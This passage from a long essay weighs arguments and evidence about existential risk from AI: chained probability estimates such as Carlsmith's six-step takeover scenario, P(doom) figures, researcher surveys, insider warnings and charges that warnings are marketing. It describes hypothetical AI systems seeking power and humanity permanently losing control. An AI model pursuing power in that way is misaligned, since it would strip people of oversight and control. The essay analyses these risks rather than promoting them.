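Proponents' favourite comparison is with chimpanzees, whose fate is now in human hands, but it has weaknesses too. Carlsmith (2021) is worried about AI but calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. People can also shape the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

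Another form of the charge is that nobody can say how superhuman AI would come about. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who calls it "purely speculative" that machines will soon build machines smarter than people, because nobody can specify the operations they would have to carry out. Häggström replies that by this standard nobody could ever predict an invention. He cites Nassim Nicholas Taleb's example of a Stone Age planner who must predict the wheel, but who could describe it exactly only by already knowing how to make one. This is a good answer to the demand for exact specifications, but Hattiangadi was objecting specifically to predictions for 2030, and a predicted date needs its own evidence.

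A very low estimate also commits a sceptic to a prediction about their own future beliefs. In a later essay, Carlsmith explains that someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent should think it less than 50 per cent likely that they will ever put it at 2 per cent, and less than 10 per cent likely that they will ever reach 10 per cent. In general, if your estimate is now *p*, the chance that it will ever reach a higher value *q* is at most

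p / q

If the chance were greater, your expected future estimate would be higher than your present one, and you should raise the present one now. A small rise can still be likely. Someone who thinks superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of arriving, and would then carry a 5 per cent risk, should put the risk at 4 per cent today and expect it to rise to 5. But a sceptic whose estimate has risen from 1 to 10 per cent since 2022 should have thought such a rise improbable. If many sceptics' estimates have risen this much, they probably started too low.

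### The chain of assumptions

Pinker made the third charge in a 2023 exchange with Hanania. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he says that people who worry about AI add one dubious assumption to another until they are far beyond experience, and that this reasoning "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain".

Hanania turned this idea into arithmetic. He listed eight reasons why proponents might be wrong and gave each a probability that he admitted he had made up:

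- AI research stagnates (35 per cent).
- We misunderstand what intelligence is (35 per cent).
- Alignment turns out to be easy (30 per cent).
- Extra intelligence brings little advantage (25 per cent).
- An AI seeks power only if somebody programs it to (25 per cent).
- AI is naturally benevolent, finds it useful to keep us around, or is held in check by other AIs (10 per cent each).

If any one of these is enough, the chance that proponents are wrong is 88 per cent. Hanania then allowed a 40 per cent chance that nothing can be done about the danger and a 40 per cent chance that politics would prevent a solution. That left about a 4 per cent chance that the danger is real and can be reduced, which he considered high enough that people should work on it.

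Hanania recognised that some of his reasons overlap. The claim about programming is arguably part of the claim that alignment is easy, and the claim about misunderstanding intelligence is close to the one about its limited advantages. Removing the duplicates raises the chance that the proponents are right from 12 to 25 per cent. A reader pointed out that the method also works in reverse. If there are ten separate ways for AI to kill us, each with a 20 per cent chance, we have an 89 per cent chance of dying. Neither calculation is very informative unless the items are separate and each is sufficient by itself.

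Carlsmith made a more careful estimate by asking how likely each of six steps is by 2070, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
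| Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. When he moved to Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's whole future (Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

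He warned readers to hold the original figures "very lightly". His low and high guesses for each step produced totals from about 1 to 40 per cent. He also shared some of Pinker's unease, because the scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions are usually wrong. But the six steps describe only one route to disaster, so the total is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. Somebody might, for example, build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

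Breaking the estimate into steps shows where people disagree. In 2023 a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, answered the same six questions and put the overall risk at 1 per cent. They considered the first three steps more likely than Carlsmith had, but they doubted the later ones, and gave only a 5 per cent chance that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of power. So they agreed with Narayanan more than with Newport.

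### Why the steps are not separate coin tosses

If six steps each have a 50 per cent chance and are independent, all six happen only 1.6 per cent of the time. But suppose the 50 per cent reflects uncertainty about what kind of world we live in. In one world AI is very hard to control and every step has a 90 per cent chance. In the other it is easy to control and every step has a 10 per cent chance. If the two worlds are equally likely, each step still has a 50 per cent chance, but the chance that all six happen is

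½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

The total is 17 times higher because each step that happens is evidence that we are in the dangerous world. Once the first step has happened, the probability that we are in that world is 90 per cent, so the second step has an 82 per cent chance of happening. The third then has an 89 per cent chance, and the rest about 90 per cent each. Multiplying these figures gives 27 per cent. Multiplication is therefore sound, but only if the forecaster really imagines at each step that the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith lists the difficulty of doing this among his reasons for caution.

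Dependence between the steps can also lower the total. A trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into acting, which would make the next step less likely. Carlsmith mentions that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, perhaps less than they should have.

A chain of requirements can count against safety as well. Suppose we are safe only if the leading company aligns its systems, its rivals align theirs, nobody steals a system and removes its safeguards, governments catch the exceptions, and all this continues as AI improves. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 59 per cent. Nate Soares of MIRI objected to Carlsmith's report on these grounds, because he thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. He reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities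 of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which give a risk of about 77 per cent. But his approach assumes that a single failure would be fatal, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny, and multiplying probabilities cannot settle who is right.

### Whether extinction probabilities mean anything

In early September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 per cent. People in the field call such a figure "P(doom)". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the number sounds scientific although no data support it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks mockingly why people who find the question too complicated do not "just make up a number".

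Pinker notes that Scott Alexander has put the risk that AI will exterminate humanity at one in five on one occasion and one in three on another. By these estimates, Pinker adds, extermination is more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. Four days after the essay appeared, Pinker returned to the origin of such "precise-sounding estimates" in Shermer's podcast *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026).

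Pinker took the odds on Rubio from a prediction market, where traders lose money if they are wrong and everyone will know the result by 2028. Human extinction has no comparable market, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen. Two people can still bet on it if the one predicting extinction is paid in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. But a single bet of this kind is no substitute for the odds from a market.

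Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief, not a measured frequency. We can test a forecaster's degrees of belief over many predictions, because about one in ten of the events they consider 10 per cent likely should happen, but we can't test estimates of extinction this way. People who think carefully about the question also disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and specialists with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. One estimate is about 170 times the other, so neither deserves the trust we would give a measurement.

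Still, rough judgements can be informative. Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers later told the physicist Richard Feynman that it was about 1 in 100. The engineers had no large trials to rely on either. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, two of which ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68. However, the engineers understood the shuttle much better than anyone understands superhuman AI.

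Price argues that we have to use such rough estimates whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. A government that ignores the risk is acting as if the probability were close to zero. Carlsmith's more modest reason for using numbers is that they make disagreement more productive. Two people can both call a risk "significant" without discovering that one means 1 per cent and the other means 40 per cent.

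The mathematician Timothy Gowers chose to act without a confident estimate of the risk. He admits in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) that he does not know how worried he ought to be. He nevertheless joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman, who had won a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million. Whether they can is also a guess. But even the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12 per cent corresponds to about ten million expected deaths if the catastrophe kills everyone. Both groups' estimates can therefore justify inexpensive research, though they lead to different conclusions about expensive measures such as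 halting AI development.

### Tiny chances of huge losses

Calculations like Gowers's invite the charge that the worry is a new version of Pascal's Wager. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that any chance of an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* finds the same kind of reasoning in campaigns about AI risk, and connects it to a blogging culture that encourages storytelling. Bostrom has described a related puzzle, "Pascal's mugging", in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon offers to pay you back many times what is in your wallet. If he promises enough, then by a simple expected-value calculation, you should hand over the wallet, however little you trust him.

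Price accepts that the puzzle is a reasonable objection to acting on tiny probabilities, but says the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". Hubinger's estimate is above 1 in 10, and even the sceptical forecasters' estimate is about 1 in 830. For comparison, Price calculates that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights.

Price holds that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Critics therefore need to be very sure they are right. Someone who is 95 per cent confident that the argument for AI risk is unsound, but who would put the risk of disaster at 10 per cent if it were sound, should still put the overall risk at 0.5 per cent or more.

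This is a good rule for deciding what to investigate but less helpful for deciding what to do, because precautions can also cause great losses. Hanania fears that alarmed politicians could delay a very beneficial technology indefinitely, as he thinks they did with nuclear power. He adds that without smarter machines, a superbug or a nuclear war might wipe out humanity. Pinker likewise published his September letter under the summary that the dangers of AI are real but "doomerism may be counterproductive". If stopping AI also carries some risk of catastrophe, Price's rule applies to that risk too, and we have to compare the two risks.

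### Distraction from present harms

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A committee of the British House of Lords later took a similar position. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

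Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this objection as the Distraction Argument:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus on future AI when they propose laws.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
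3. So it distracts from those harms.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have long dominated policy debates and have usually played risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, although they accept that some distraction is possible.

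Their examples prove that politicians can deal with present harms while other people talk about extinction. But they don't show how many more laws politicians would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. To find out whether one message crowds out another, researchers need to compare people who receive the first message with people who don't.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening paragraphs that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences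 in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

The items about existential risk made people more worried about it. In the first and third experiments, the items raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Whatever people had read, they considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

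One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction leaves less for everything else. But participants read a few items once and answered questions straight away. Newspapers and parliaments face tighter limits, because front-page space and committee hearings are scarce. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.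 It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Even if talk of extinction takes attention from present harms, it may not take too much. A 10 per cent risk of extinction would justify some loss of attention to other problems, but a one-in-a-million risk would justify almost none. The Distraction Argument therefore can't replace an estimate of the risk, and critics who think such estimates are meaningless are in a weak position to use it.

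The two sets of problems also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI already does to politics and society can make other existential risks worse. A country that can't agree on basic facts, for instance, will find it harder to respond to a pandemic. Some measures, such as outside testing of AI systems and a duty to report serious incidents, could help against present and future dangers. Other measures help with only one. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and abusive text from training data, which may make today's chatbots fairer but might do nothing to stop a superhuman AI from seeking power.

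## What AI researchers believe, and whether those who warn have an interest

Sceptics often argue that if superhuman AI threatened everyone, the people who build AI would be the first to know, and that most of them aren't worried. Pollsters have tested the second claim since 2016. Their results differ widely, mainly because they asked different questions and different people chose to answer.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

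In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled 193 fellows of the AAAI, the main American AI society, and 80 replied. He asked them when we will achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni added the last two groups together and wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that, for 92.5 per cent of the fellows, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. The headline said that the experts did not consider superintelligence a threat to humanity.

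Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive and drawn a conclusion about whether it was dangerous. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about the risk, had himself answered "more than 25 years". The reply is correct, because three quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive eventually and the poll did not cover what they thought would happen then. It does show that in 2016 a quarter of these senior researchers rejected the premise that superintelligence is possible.

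### Surveys that ask about the danger

In the same year AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, ran the first of four surveys that did cover the danger. It heard from 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, about 21 per cent of those it contacted. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, and a 20 per cent chance that it would be extremely good.

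People usually cite the 2023 survey, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in six leading venues during the previous year, about 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 (15 per cent) took part. Everyone who completed the survey answered a general question about the long-run effects of AI and one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random.

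| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction, assuming that machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

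The last row is inconsistent with the second. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. People made the same mistake when Tversky and Kahneman asked them about floods, judging a flood more likely when the question mentioned a cause. The medians are therefore rough, and the difference between 5 and 10 per cent has no meaning.

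The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave high estimates. On the general question, 38 per cent of respondents put at least a 10 per cent chance on an extremely bad outcome, and one in ten put at least 25 per cent on it. Most respondents, 68 per cent, thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

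Sceptics can find support in the same data. About 55 per cent of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Grace and colleagues also asked about eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043. Respondents rated acting to gain power the least likely, though the argument for risk depends most on that step. Given a summary of Stuart Russell's version of the alignment problem, 54 per cent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57 per cent called it harder than other problems, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. Many researchers seem to take the danger seriously without accepting the whole argument for it.

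The full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the views of respondents to the 2024 survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task had already moved from 2060 to 2047.

### The open question

The largest survey gives a very different impression. In a study published in 2025, Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London heard from more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only about 3 per cent named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them.

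This does not contradict a median of 5 per cent. An open question measures what comes to mind first, while a request for a probability measures how likely people think an outcome is once the pollster has named it. Suppose every researcher thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI will flood politics with disinformation and a 5 per cent chance that it will destroy humanity. Nearly all of them might name disinformation when asked for a worry, though they would all answer 5 per cent if asked for the probability of extinction.

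Each method also has its own bias. People who name a single worry leave out others they take seriously. People who must give a number for an outcome they have never considered will give one, and it may be higher than they would defend in an argument.

AI Impacts found a similar order of concerns in its 2023 survey, which offered respondents a list. Of those respondents, 86 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 per cent thought the same of worsening inequality. So most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but the claim that would reassure the public, that most of them rule it out, is false.

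### Who replies and who pays

A low response rate can distort a survey if people who reply differ from those who don't. A reader called lilly raised this objection in a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suggesting that researchers unconcerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* states the critics' conclusion in its headline.

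Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Respondents received $50 each, which gave unconcerned people a reason to take part. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of superhuman machines. They had no strong motive to seek out the survey, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5 per cent. By comparison, O'Donovan's survey had a response rate of 4 per cent, and its organisers apparently excluded a fifth of the completed forms.

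These answers make a large bias unlikely, but even a small one could change the median. On the general question, 57.8 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, but they make up only about 9 per cent of everyone invited. For the median of the whole group to be at least 5 per cent, about 49 per cent of non-respondents would have to agree with them. If non-respondents were ten percentage points less likely than respondents to do so, the true median would be below 5 per cent. Many researchers would still be concerned even if the bias were larger. If only a quarter of non-respondents agreed, about 30 per cent of the whole group would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

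The known differences between groups partly cancel out. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and gave less extreme forecasts, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often and gave higher estimates of the risk. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded at similar rates.

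*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard with a strongly self-selected audience. The audience answered almost the same extinction question as the researchers, and even before the talk their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. If alarmed people had dominated the AI Impacts surveys to that extent, the surveys' medians would have been far above 5 per cent.

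Some critics suspect that AI Impacts wants to please funders who worry about AI risk. Grace replies that money for such work has been easy to find, and that it would be strange for the group to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias while trying to introduce it. The first reply is weak, because sympathetic funders may be the reason the money is easy to find. The second is better, and outsiders can check the questions and the analysis. If funding has an influence, it probably affects the choice of topics, since a group with other interests might not have asked four questions about extinction-level outcomes.

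A more serious problem is that forecasts depend on how the question is framed. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at all *tasks* by 2047, but an even chance of doing so at all *occupations* only by 2116, although the two events are nearly identical. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. When the team first gave examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude.

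Grace doubts that AI researchers round tiny estimates up to 5 per cent, because someone whose real estimate was 0.0001 per cent would write 0 or 1. People who have thought a lot about the subject also give numbers similar to, or slightly higher than, those of people who have not. These are fair replies, but the similarity between the two groups suggests that expertise has little influence on the estimates.

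AI researchers have also been poor at forecasting their own field. In 2023 they expected it to be 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, Alpöge and Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis.

### Scaling, safety concepts and slowing down

In March 2025 a panel appointed by the AAAI published a poll of 475 people, mostly researchers. About 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question concerned only one route to AGI, so someone could answer as the majority did and still expect a new method to succeed within ten years. People nevertheless often cite the result as evidence that experts are sceptical about the danger.

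Severin Field examined the reasons for such opinions in a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Even so, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

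Some sceptics may change their minds if they learn the arguments, but the correlation between knowing the arguments and being concerned has another explanation. People who already find the danger plausible read more about it, just as people who believe in astrology know more about the signs of the zodiac. The survey's sample is small, but it does show that many unconcerned researchers have never come across one of the argument's main steps, so their lack of concern is not a considered rejection of it.

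Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. Company staff see unreleased systems and may know more. They may also have joined because they already expected rapid progress, and their shares are worth more if it happens. We can't tell from the interviews which of these reasons explain the difference.

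Support among AI researchers for slowing development seems to have grown. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress. In November 2026 *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. If the two groups are comparable, that is a large change in three years. But "slowing or stopping" combines a mild preference with a drastic one, and the 2023 question was about optimism, not policy.

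### Superforecasters and specialists

AI researchers are not trained forecasters, so it makes sense to ask people who are. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in various risks. Over several months they made predictions, debated them in teams and revised them. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent and the median AI specialist put it at 3 per cent, a gap that the months of debate had hardly narrowed.

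The tournament also included questions about the near future. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI did win gold by then, so both groups were badly wrong, though the specialists had considered this result almost four times as likely.

Forecasters have mostly continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to eighteen months. This record weakens the common argument that those leaders should be ignored because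 their predictions about capability are mere salesmanship.

Superforecasters who underestimate AI's progress should probably revise their predicted dates for advanced AI, and any estimate of the risk that relies on it being far off. Their error is much weaker evidence that they are wrong about extinction, because someone can predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about what goals a superhuman system would have, or whether institutions could contain it. In a later review, the institute found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk.

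### Warnings from inside the companies

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing this risk should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and ...". Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence contains no probability, date or proposal, which helped people with very different views to sign it. The statement shows that some serious researchers are worried, but not how common that worry is in the field, because the list of signatures doesn't show how many people declined to sign.

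In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Among them were OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories wrote that there is "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development, but they did not call for a slowdown itself. They said competition keeps each company from slowing down alone.

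The warnings became much blunter on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching the first stage of training. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. According to Coxon, executives and senior researchers speak moderately to the press but express more fear in private. His post had 24 million views when Zeteo published its article.

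Others followed within days, including people who still worked at the companies. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent risk of extinction within a decade came from this exchange. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported it together with the accusation that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the risk at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

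In a joint appeal, AI pioneers and company executives warned of an intelligence explosion (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). These insiders know things that outsiders don't, but they are also self-selected. Colleagues who think the danger is small have little reason to resign or post about it, so the number of warnings is a poor guide to what most employees believe.

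### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Many people were suspicious of these warnings because companies can profit from frightening the public. One charge is that the warnings are advertising, because saying a product might destroy the world makes it sound powerful, which attracts investors. Another is that they are meant to bring about regulation that established companies can afford and their rivals can't.

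The second form has prominent supporters. In 2023 Andrew Ng said that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture their regulators. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the same accusation against Anthropic.

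The economic argument is sound. If a licence to develop advanced AI cost every company $20 million a year, a company with revenues of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of them on it, while a start-up with $10 million couldn't afford to enter the market. The suspicion also had some basis in events, since in May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the US Senate that the government should license the most capable AI systems.

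Scott Alexander rejects the charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, and the history supports him. Wiener and Good published their warnings half a century before any of these companies existed. In February 2015, before OpenAI was founded and when he had no AI model to sell, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

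The companies also have not behaved as the regulation theory predicts. When California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI in 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although it applied only to the most expensive models and spared small developers. A defender of the theory can answer that companies want rules written on their own terms. That may well be true, but it is a much weaker claim, since almost every industry wants the same.

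The marketing theory fits the campaigners worst of all. In Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), people who warn of the danger attack the company that talks about it most. Coxon's resignation is harder to interpret. He gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable start-ups, which suggests sincerity, but he also gained a large audience and may have kept any shares he already owned. His claim that executives sound more frightened in private than in public would, if true, count strongly against the marketing theory, which predicts the opposite. But it is one former employee's report of conversations that nobody else can check.

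Sincere belief and self-interest can also support each other. The founders of several AI companies argued that because superhuman AI was dangerous, careful people should build it first. Acting on this argument has made them very rich. They may believe it, but people rarely examine a convenient argument as closely as an inconvenient one. Suspicion is therefore most justified when executives move from "this is dangerous" to "therefore we should continue". Many people who gain nothing by it agree that the technology is dangerous, but the argument for continuing comes mostly from people who benefit from it.

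The companies' calls for restraint deserve similar scrutiny. The heads of rival companies began making them in September 2026, and Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* discusses why their competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. Each company would benefit if the others slowed down, so it gives up little by making a public appeal. Accepting a binding limit, with outside inspectors, would be better evidence of sincerity.

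### What doubters stand to gain

Casting doubt on a danger can also be profitable. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), the risk researcher Seth Baum compared AI with tobacco, global warming and industrial chemicals. In each case, companies that wanted to avoid regulation paid for research and publicity that made the danger look uncertain. They did not have to prove their products safe, because governments tend to wait while experts seem to disagree.

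Baum thought that scepticism about superintelligence was still mostly honest intellectual debate. He thought large companies might exploit it later, and would probably succeed, because the subject is inherently uncertain and there are already plenty of sceptics to quote. The comparison with tobacco is limited, because by the 1960s doctors had strong statistical evidence that smoking kills, whereas nobody has comparable data on superhuman AI. Doubting the danger of AI is therefore far more reasonable than doubting the danger of smoking was then.

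This side of the debate has since attracted funding as well. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a new campaign group that set out to oppose politicians who favour strict regulation of AI. Its supporters committed more than $100 million. Individual sceptics have interests too. LeCun spent years as chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave its models away and would have suffered from restrictions on open release. He now runs his own company. Ng invests in AI start-ups.

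None of this shows that LeCun or Ng is insincere, just as Altman's wealth does not show that he is. The strength of LeCun's argument about how machines acquire motives does not depend on who makes it. People's motives matter mainly where outsiders have to take their word, for example about how an unreleased model behaved in a company's own tests. A company may even benefit from telling investors that superintelligence is near and legislators that its dangers are remote.

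## Whether the argument should rest on expert agreement

Most people can't check the mathematics of reinforcement learning or examine an unreleased model, so they have to decide how far to trust those who can. Some sceptics think this settles the matter. Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, called the probability of a "singularity" exceedingly small and added that most leading AI researchers agree. Andrew Ng's *Existential Risk?* (2023) passes on the linguist Chris Manning's remark that a "large, quiet majority" in AI builds useful software and does not share the fear of extinction. In full, the argument from authority runs:

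1. On technical questions, laypeople should believe what the experts believe.
2. The experts on superhuman AI are AI researchers.
3. Most AI researchers are not worried about it.
4. So laypeople should not be worried either.

The claim about what researchers think is the easiest to test. Few researchers name extinction as their main concern, but in the largest surveys that asked for its probability, the median answer was 5 per cent. A person can give that estimate and still feel quite calm about the risk.

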